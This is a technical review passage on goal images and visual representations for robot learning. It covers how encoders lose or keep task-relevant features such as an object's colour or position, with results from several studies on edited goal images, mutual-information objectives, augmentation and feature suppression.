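Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, found that an image of the robot's own scene was a much better goal than a drawing. They compared embeddings from existing networks without training any of them on drawings. CLIP did best in most of the tests in a simulated kitchen.

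Their method takes two goal pictures, one from before the task and one from after it, and compares the change between them with the change in the robot's scene:

similarity = cos(ψ(x_t) − ψ(x_0), ψ(g_after) − ψ(g_before))

Here ψ is the encoder, x_0 and x_t are the first and current camera images, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. Suppose an embedding has one number for how far a microwave is open and one for the colour of the kitchen. The two goal pictures have embeddings (0, 5) and (1, 5), and the robot's kitchen starts at (0, 2). Comparing the current image directly with the second goal picture gives a cosine of 0.98 while the microwave is closed and 0.96 once it is open, so the score falls when the robot finishes the task. Opening the microwave changes the embedding by (1, 0) in both the goal pictures and the robot's kitchen, so comparing the changes gives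 a cosine of 1.

Subtraction also removes the effect of a second mug that stays still, because the mug cancels out of both the goal pictures, wherever it stands in them, and the robot's images. If the robot knocks the mug, the change gains an extra component and the similarity falls, as the user would want. A television that changes during the attempt also lowers the similarity. This reasoning assumes that objects add separately to the embedding, which is only roughly true of real encoders, and the study didn't test it with distractors.

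Cui and colleagues ranked frames from recordings of the simulated kitchen by this similarity, then measured what percentage of the top 25 showed the finished task. The table gives the averages for CLIP. Picking frames at random from recordings of a single task would have given 11.4%.

| Goal pictures | Recordings of one task | Recordings of all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
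| Photographs from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |

The results for drawings ranged from 0% for one door to 98% for another. Training a policy on sketches probably explains much of the difference from RT-Sketch, but the tests also differ in other ways. The drawings came from a separate collection, whereas Sundaresan and colleagues traced theirs over the robot's own view. The images of the same kitchen had the same background as the recordings, so clutter did not put them at a disadvantage. Cui and colleagues note that their method often requires removing the arm from view and doesn't suit tasks defined by an object's position, which RT-Sketch's main test measured.

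### Editing the current view

A program can also make a goal image by editing the robot's current camera image, so that the clutter matches the scene instead of being left out. This avoids the problem Bui and colleagues suspected, that a person arranging the goal jostles the neighbouring objects. But the editing program can introduce unintended changes.

Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, limit such changes with a method called SGE-Goal. It starts from the camera image and an instruction in words:

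1. Existing detectors find the object named in the instruction and mark it with a mask.
2. A fine-tuned image model predicts a second mask, showing where the object will be afterwards.
3. Another fine-tuned model draws the goal image, using the camera image, the instruction and both masks.

The last model's training includes a penalty for changing anything outside the masks:

L = ‖(Î − I) ⊙ (1 − M)‖² / N

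where I is the original image, Î is the edited one, M is 1 inside either mask and 0 elsewhere, and N is the number of pixel values. An edit that moves the second mug raises the penalty both where the mug was and where it now appears.

The training masks come from robot recordings, without human labelling. A program tracks every object and separates those that moved from those that didn't. An object the robot knocked by accident could therefore count as part of the task.

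Chatterjee and colleagues gave the edited images, along with the instruction, to existing goal-conditioned policies. The table shows one policy's success rates in CALVIN, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, for a single step and for five steps in a row.

| Source of the goal image | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| True final frame | 73.6% | not tested |
| SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, a general image editor | 63.3% | 4.4% |
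| SGE-Goal's base model before fine-tuning | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| No goal image, instruction only | 59.0% | 0.2% |

On a single step, the policy succeeded less often with the base model's images than with no goal image, so a misleading image can be worse than none. Over five steps, mistakes can build up because each edit starts from the previous edited image. If the steps succeeded independently, all five would succeed 21% of the time with SGE-Goal and 10% with Gemini. SGE-Goal did better than that and Gemini did worse. Accumulated editing errors can't be the only reason success drops over five steps, because it also collapsed when the policy had no images.

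Across nine sources of goal images, success was closely related to whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state (rank correlation about 0.9) and had little to do with how realistic the picture looked. In a second simulator, built to mimic a real robot, every source did poorly. Gemini succeeded in 12 of 96 runs, and the two versions of SGE-Goal in 10 and 8. Chatterjee and colleagues haven't yet tested their images on a physical robot, and they note that their method can disturb nearby objects more than an editor that changes little.

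An accurately edited goal image shows the second mug where it already stands, so matching the image means leaving it alone. The user doesn't have to mark it as irrelevant, but the detector still has to use the instruction to pick the right mug. If the television picture later changes or someone moves the second mug, the goal image is out of date, and the policy may try to put the mug back.

### Labels that choose what counts

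A person can also keep the whole goal image and specify which of its properties count. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) does this with simple questions about pairs of images, such as which one has brighter light or a door that is open wider. The answers are weak labels, because they give an order but no measurements. A generative model trained on them gives each property its own number, and an encoder learns to read those numbers from an image. The user then lists the properties that matter, and the reward ignores the rest:

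r = −‖e_I(s) − e_I(g)‖²

where e_I(s) and e_I(g) contain only the listed numbers for the scene and the goal image. Suppose the numbers are the mug's position, the second mug's position and the brightness, with values (2, 7, 0.9) in the scene and (5, 1, 0.4) in the goal image. The squared distance over all three is 9 + 36 + 0.25 = 45.25, most of it due to the second mug. If the user lists only the first mug's position, the distance is 9.

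One simulated test resembles the case of the second mug. A robot arm had to push a blue object to its place in the goal image, with a red and a green object also on the table. The task specified only the listed properties of the goal image, so the red and green objects could be in different places in the image and in the scene. The agent learned faster than it did with RIG or Skew-Fit, especially in the more complex scenes. The score measured only the blue object's position, not whether the robot disturbed the others.

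Most of this gain came from the practice goals the agent set itself, which varied only the listed properties. When the researchers added the new distance to Skew-Fit without changing its practice goals, it helped slightly in harder tasks such as the one with three objects. The user also has to list the properties before the policy trains, so a policy that has learned to ignore the second mug can't fetch it later without more training. The researchers warn that a wrong set of properties can leave the agent "blinded" to parts of the world.

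Qian, You and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Representation for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use labels that identify only which attribute two images share, such as the colour of a cup. Their autoencoder represents the cup with separate vectors for shape, colour and position. If two images show cups of the same colour, swapping their colour vectors should not change the rebuilt images, and training penalises any change. To make the position vector correspond to real positions, the decoder draws the cup in the middle of the table and then shifts it by an amount calculated from that vector.

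The reward compares only the position vectors, so changing the cup's colour or the lighting should have little effect on it. Qian and colleagues report that their agent learned to push a cup in simulation faster than earlier methods, and that the policy transferred to a real robot without further training. But the encoder describes only one cup. With two cups on the table, it couldn't represent the second one separately, and a reward based on position alone would be the same whichever cup reached the goal.

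## Representations that discard what the task needs

An encoder is over-invariant when it merges two situations that the task treats differently. Suppose an encoder φ gives two scenes, s₁ and s₂, the same embedding. This is a fault in either of two cases:

- The best action is different in s₁ and s₂, so a policy that receives only the embedding must be wrong in at least one of them.
- One scene satisfies the goal and the other doesn't, so the goal distance is the same for success and failure.

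Whether an encoder can safely discard a detail depends on the task, and sometimes on the current state. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), a study of robots that learn by imitation, gives the example of shadows and surface texture, which may be irrelevant in one state but show an object's pose in another.

A goal distance needs more information than a policy does. In the four-cell corridor with the goal at the far end, the agent should move right from each of the first three cells. An encoder could merge those cells without harming the policy, but the goal distance would then stay the same until the agent reached the goal.

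Adding more invariance can't restore a detail that the encoder has discarded, and only merges more scenes. If a red mug on the tray and a blue mug on the tray both have the embedding (4, 1), a later network that receives only the embedding gives the same output for both. Real encoders rarely produce exactly equal embeddings, but if the difference is tiny, amplifying it also amplifies the noise. Recovering the colour requires retraining the encoder or giving the later network another input, such as the original image. An encoder that keeps an irrelevant detail such as brightness is easier to correct, because a later layer can learn to multiply that value by zero.

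### Which training objectives keep enough

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, worked out which objectives rule this fault out. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H is uncertainty, measured here in bits. If Z and Z′ are the embeddings before and after an action A, the three objectives are:

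- **Forward information**, I(Z′; Z, A): the current embedding and the action should predict the next embedding.
- **State-only information**, I(Z′; Z): the current embedding should predict the next one without the action. Contrastive learning over time does this when the videos don't record actions.
- **Inverse information**, I(A; Z′ | Z): the two embeddings should reveal the action between them.

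Rakelly and colleagues call an encoder Q\*-sufficient if it merges two states only when every action has the same optimal value in both. They prove that any encoder that maximises forward information meets this condition for every reward that depends only on the state. The other two objectives don't guarantee it, and more data wouldn't fix this, because the analysis already assumes that the recordings cover every state and action and that the networks fit perfectly.

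### A mug that the arm has not touched

A small example shows how the objectives differ. A robot arm starts at the centre of a tabletop, with a mug on the left or the right, equally often. A coin flip decides whether the arm moves left or right. The arm stops above the tabletop without touching anything, and the recording ends. The table gives the information, in bits, for encoders that record different things.

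| What the encoder records | Inverse information | State-only information | Forward information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mug only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Arm and mug | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The arm's final position reveals which way it moved, so when a coin flip chooses the direction, an encoder that records only the arm has all the inverse information available. Recording the mug as well adds none. But if the robot's task is to finish above the mug, it needs the mug's position before it moves. Given just the arm's position, it can only guess, and it succeeds half the time.

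Rakelly and colleagues also prove that requiring the embedding to predict the current reward doesn't solve this. In the example, the encoder can merge the two starting scenes, where the reward is zero either way, and keep the four final scenes apart. The embedding is then enough to predict every action and reward, but it still lacks the information the robot needs to choose which way to go. Looking several steps ahead, as AC-State does, would help only if the arm moved the mug in some of the recordings.

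Maximizing state-only information can instead discard the arm's position. An encoder that records only the mug reaches the maximum, because the coin flip makes the arm's next position unpredictable. This encoder gives the scene the same embedding whether the arm ends above the mug or on the other side of the table.

Only maximizing forward information requires the encoder to keep both positions, but it also requires the encoder to keep predictable distractors. Suppose a lamp is on throughout half of the recordings and off throughout the rest. Encoding the lamp's state raises the forward information from 2 bits to 3, so the encoder has to keep it. It would also have to keep the position of a stationary second mug that starts in varying places. A lamp that flips at random in every frame adds no forward information. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller general representation would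 suffice for every task, which makes sense because some task could depend on the lamp or the second mug.

### Catching fruit

Rakelly and colleagues tested these predictions in *catcher*, a video game in which a paddle moves sideways to catch falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 steps of random play, trained an encoder with each objective, then froze it and trained a policy on its output. The paddle doesn't control the fruit, so an encoder can maximize inverse information without recording the fruit's position. A decoder could not accurately recover that position from the resulting embedding, and the policy trained on it learned more slowly and reached a lower score.

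In a variant of the game, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. The gripper's next state depends only on the action, so maximizing state-only information does not require the embedding to record it. A decoder trained on that embedding predicted the gripper's state at about chance level. Maximizing forward information produced useful embeddings in both games.

The gap widened when Rakelly and colleagues replaced the background with ten coloured circles, redrawn at random at every step. The encoder trained on inverse information then failed in both games. The results were similar in the original game when the circles bounced around the screen, but the paper warns that a small network trained on forward information might focus on a more complex moving background.

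The encoder probably discarded information about the fruit partly because the inverse model's embedding was restricted as far as possible without making the model's action predictions worse. Without that limit, the encoder might have kept this information, although its training would not have required it to.

An object the agent cannot affect can still matter to the task, as the fruit does. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that might learn to ignore the colour of a traffic light. *CF-JEPA* uses an inverse model to separate out what the agent controls, so it would probably put the fruit or the traffic light in the part of the representation that its planner ignores.

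### The same losses in recent world models

*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in newer methods. One of its tests used a version of Pong in which the agent controls both bats. The team trained each encoder on 10 million random episodes, froze it, and then trained probes, small networks that each predict one feature from the embedding. In the table, 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

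| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Inverse model | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for this game | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The inverse model that Ivashkov and colleagues proposed kept only what the agent controls. LeWorldModel, which prevents collapse by pushing its embeddings towards a normal distribution, kept only the slowly changing score. The untrained network preserved more about the ball than either, so training had removed that information. Tuning recovered most of the information LeWorldModel had lost in Pong, but not in two more complex games, and it made almost no difference to the inverse model.

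MotionJEPA adds a network that embeds the difference between two successive images, and trains the embeddings of those images to predict the embedded difference. The ball moves between images, so the embeddings have to record the ball. Another term in the objective encourages slow features such as the score. The objective would also encourage the encoder to record a television, because its picture changes too.

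The only distractor in the planning tests was a motionless wood-grain background that differed between attempts. Across four simulated tasks, short plans succeeded 81.8% of the time with MotionJEPA, 77.2% with an inverse model and 20.4% with LeWorldModel. Although its representation left out the ball in Pong, the inverse model planned well here, probably because these tasks concern the agent and the objects it moves.

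### Training that erases colour

Over-invariance can also come from image augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image while keeping the desired output the same. Changing the brightness trains a network to ignore brightness, and changing the hue trains it to ignore colour. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that contrastive learning on photographs commonly uses hue shifts and greyscale copies, although identifying bird species requires colour. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger colour changes left less information about colour in the embedding and lowered accuracy at recognising flowers and food.

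*Planckian Jitter* (2022) trains with the colour changes that realistic light sources would cause, instead of arbitrary ones. Accuracy at recognising flowers rose from 30.0% to about 42.8%, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of everyday things, fell from 59.9% to 47.3%. Combining the embeddings from the two kinds of training gave higher accuracy than either alone, with 51.7% on flowers and 63.5% on CIFAR-100.

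The fault also appears in robots. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, studied SmolVLA, a policy that takes images and a verbal instruction. In simulation, a carefully chosen spotlight reduced its success rate to zero. Training on images with large random changes in hue, saturation and brightness seemed to solve the problem. On one set of tasks, the policy then succeeded 89.8% of the time in normal light and 93.2% under the spotlight.

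They then had a real arm pick up either a red or a blue ball as instructed, a task that depends on colour. The table gives success rates over 80 attempts.

| Training images | Normal light | Coloured spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All colour properties altered | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Altered, but hue unchanged | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The results in the middle row are close to chance. In normal light, the policy succeeded 39 times, picked up the wrong ball 37 times and failed in some other way four times. Leaving the hue unchanged in training fixed this without making the policy less robust on a task where colour didn't matter. Hue-preserving images barely helped π0.5, a larger policy, which succeeded 51.3% of the time with them and 47.5% with unaltered images. In both cases, it failed mostly by choosing the wrong colour, and Watanabe and colleagues suspect its original training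 is responsible.

The encoder would lose the same information from a goal image. If the right mug and the second mug differ only in colour, an encoder that discards colour gives the same embedding whichever mug is on the tray. The goal distance could then be zero with the wrong mug on the tray.

### When an easy feature crowds out the rest

Removing colour changes from contrastive training can cause a different problem. Two crops of one photograph usually have the same colours, so a network can match them by colour and never learn to recognise the object. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) calls this feature suppression, meaning that a network uses some of the features that would solve its training problem and ignores the others.

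For example, suppose the network has to find the matching view among 256 candidates. Guessing at random gives a loss of ln 256 ≈ 5.5. If both views of an image carry the same 4-bit number, and the numbers are spread evenly, then 16 candidates share each number, and the network can lower the loss to ln 16 ≈ 2.8 by using only the number. With an 8-bit number, each candidate has a different number, so the loss can fall to zero without the network learning anything about the picture.

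Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built image collections of this kind and found that a few bits of an easy shared feature could suppress other features or prevent the network from learning them at all. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports a similar result when each image has its own watermark in the corner. The contrastive loss quickly dropped to zero, leaving little incentive to learn what the images showed.

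Chen and colleagues placed handwritten digits on a shared canvas and found that large digits can also suppress smaller ones. Adding more digits did little harm when they were all the same size. A classifier on the embedding identified single digits 98.9% of the time after training with eight such digits, the same as after training with one. A large kettle could therefore suppress the mug more than several other mugs would.

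According to *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), an irrelevant feature can suppress a relevant one when it varies more and the embedding is too small for both. Larger embeddings reduce the effect. But Chen and colleagues' examples suggest that the choice of pairs matters at least as much as embedding size, since a watermark that differs between images wouldn't help match two views unless they shared it.

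*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) pulls together the embeddings of the same state and goal seen from different viewpoints or in different lighting, to make them less sensitive to those changes. It also pushes apart the embeddings of images that look alike but show a different state or have a different goal. Without these look-alike pairs, invariance training would remove the embeddings' sensitivity to state and goal.

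### Pixels against DINO features

An encoder can also keep an object but lose its exact position. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling*, first released in October 2025, may show this in its comparison of pixel and DINO distance. A model generates videos of a robot doing a task, and the robot carries out one of them. If it fails, the model generates two new plans, and the robot tries the one that differs more from the failed plans. The distance compares plans with each other, not a scene with a goal image, but it still depends on which visual differences the measure captures.

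In one task, the robot pushes a brick up a slope so that it slides back and stops on a grey band. The robot doesn't know the friction, so it has to find the right height by trial and error. In the other, it opens a box whose lid either lifts or slides. The table gives the average number of new plans the robot needed before succeeding when the backgrounds varied at random, so lower is better.

| Way of choosing the next plan | Slide the brick | Open the box |
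|---|---|---|
| No comparison with failed plans | 6.09 | 1.91 |
| Pixel distance | 4.89 | 1.79 |
| DINO distance | 5.56 | 1.65 |
| Pixel distance after masking the background | 4.53 | 1.65 |
| DINO distance after masking the background | 5.54 | 1.65 |

The paper suggests that DINO discards fine spatial detail. If so, its features might be almost the same for two plans that push the brick to slightly different heights, whereas lifting a lid and sliding it are easier to tell apart.

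The masking results are consistent with this explanation. Masking the background improved pixel distance on both tasks and brought it level with DINO on the box. Masking barely changed DINO's result on the brick, so the background probably did not limit DINO there.

The differences are small, however, and the paper gives no error margins for this test. In its main experiment, its own method had a standard error of 0.26 on the brick task and 0.10 on the box task. If the errors here were similar, the gap between pixel and DINO distance would be nearly two standard errors for the brick and about one for the box. With ordinary backgrounds, the choice of distance made little difference.

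### How to find what an encoder has lost

The training loss doesn't reveal these faults. In another of Karmann and colleagues' games, a dinosaur jumps over cacti. After 5,000 training steps, LeWorldModel's embedding recorded the dinosaur well, but by 20,000 steps it had lost that information, with no sign of this in the loss. Errors in predicted value can be just as uninformative. When Rakelly and colleagues trained networks to predict the optimal values from each embedding, the average error was about the same for good and bad encoders, although the policies based on the bad ones performed much worse.

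A direct test measures how far apart the embeddings are for pairs of images that differ only in a task feature, such as the mug's position. This complements the denoising factor, which compares how much embeddings differ when only the noise changes with how much they differ between random observations. If an encoder records only the robot's arm, moving the mug wouldn't change its embedding, but it would still have a perfect denoising factor of 1, because changing the lighting doesn't affect the embedding either and random observations show the arm in different places.

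Another version of this test removes a feature from the images and checks whether performance drops. Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera images to greyscale. On one set of tasks, success fell from 89.4% to 10.0% for the policy trained on unaltered images, but went from 89.8% to 90.5% for the policy trained with altered colours. The second result indicates that the policy no longer used colour, though it could be mistaken for robustness.

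Probes can show which objects are missing, but a few precautions make them more reliable:

- **Break up correlations.** If the bat usually follows the ball, a probe can infer the bat's position from the ball's. Karmann and colleagues drew starting positions and actions at random to reduce this problem.
- **Compare with an untrained network.** An error of 0.16 for the ball sounds good until the random network scores 0.14.
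- **Test the distance as well.** A powerful probe can recover a position that hardly affects the embedding. If moving the mug changes the distance by 0.01 and moving the arm changes it by 5, the encoder has kept the mug but the reward barely depends on it.

Reports of success under distractors should also give the success rate in clean scenes. A policy that falls from 80% to 60% loses a quarter of its success but still does better than one that stays at 40%. *JEPA-Bisim* kept most of its success on PushT when the background changed, but its success rate before the change was 12 points below DINO-WM's.

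Tests in clean scenes reveal the loss of a feature only if some tasks depend on that feature. The policy that ignored colour matched the ordinary one on the standard object tasks, and the loss showed only when it had to choose between two balls. The measure of success can also miss failures, since RT-Sketch's position error was low even when it left cans lying on their sides. Averages over tasks can hide the same problem. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), altering the appearance of training images raised success by an estimated 10.0 points on average but lowered it by 11.4 points on one task.

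For the kitchen table, two pairs of photographs would test for both kinds of error. In the first pair, the two mugs swap places, putting the wrong one on the tray. In the second, only the second mug moves, across the table. The distance to the goal image should differ between the photographs in the first pair and stay the same in the second. An encoder that can't tell the mugs apart fails on the first pair, and one that records both mugs fails on the second.
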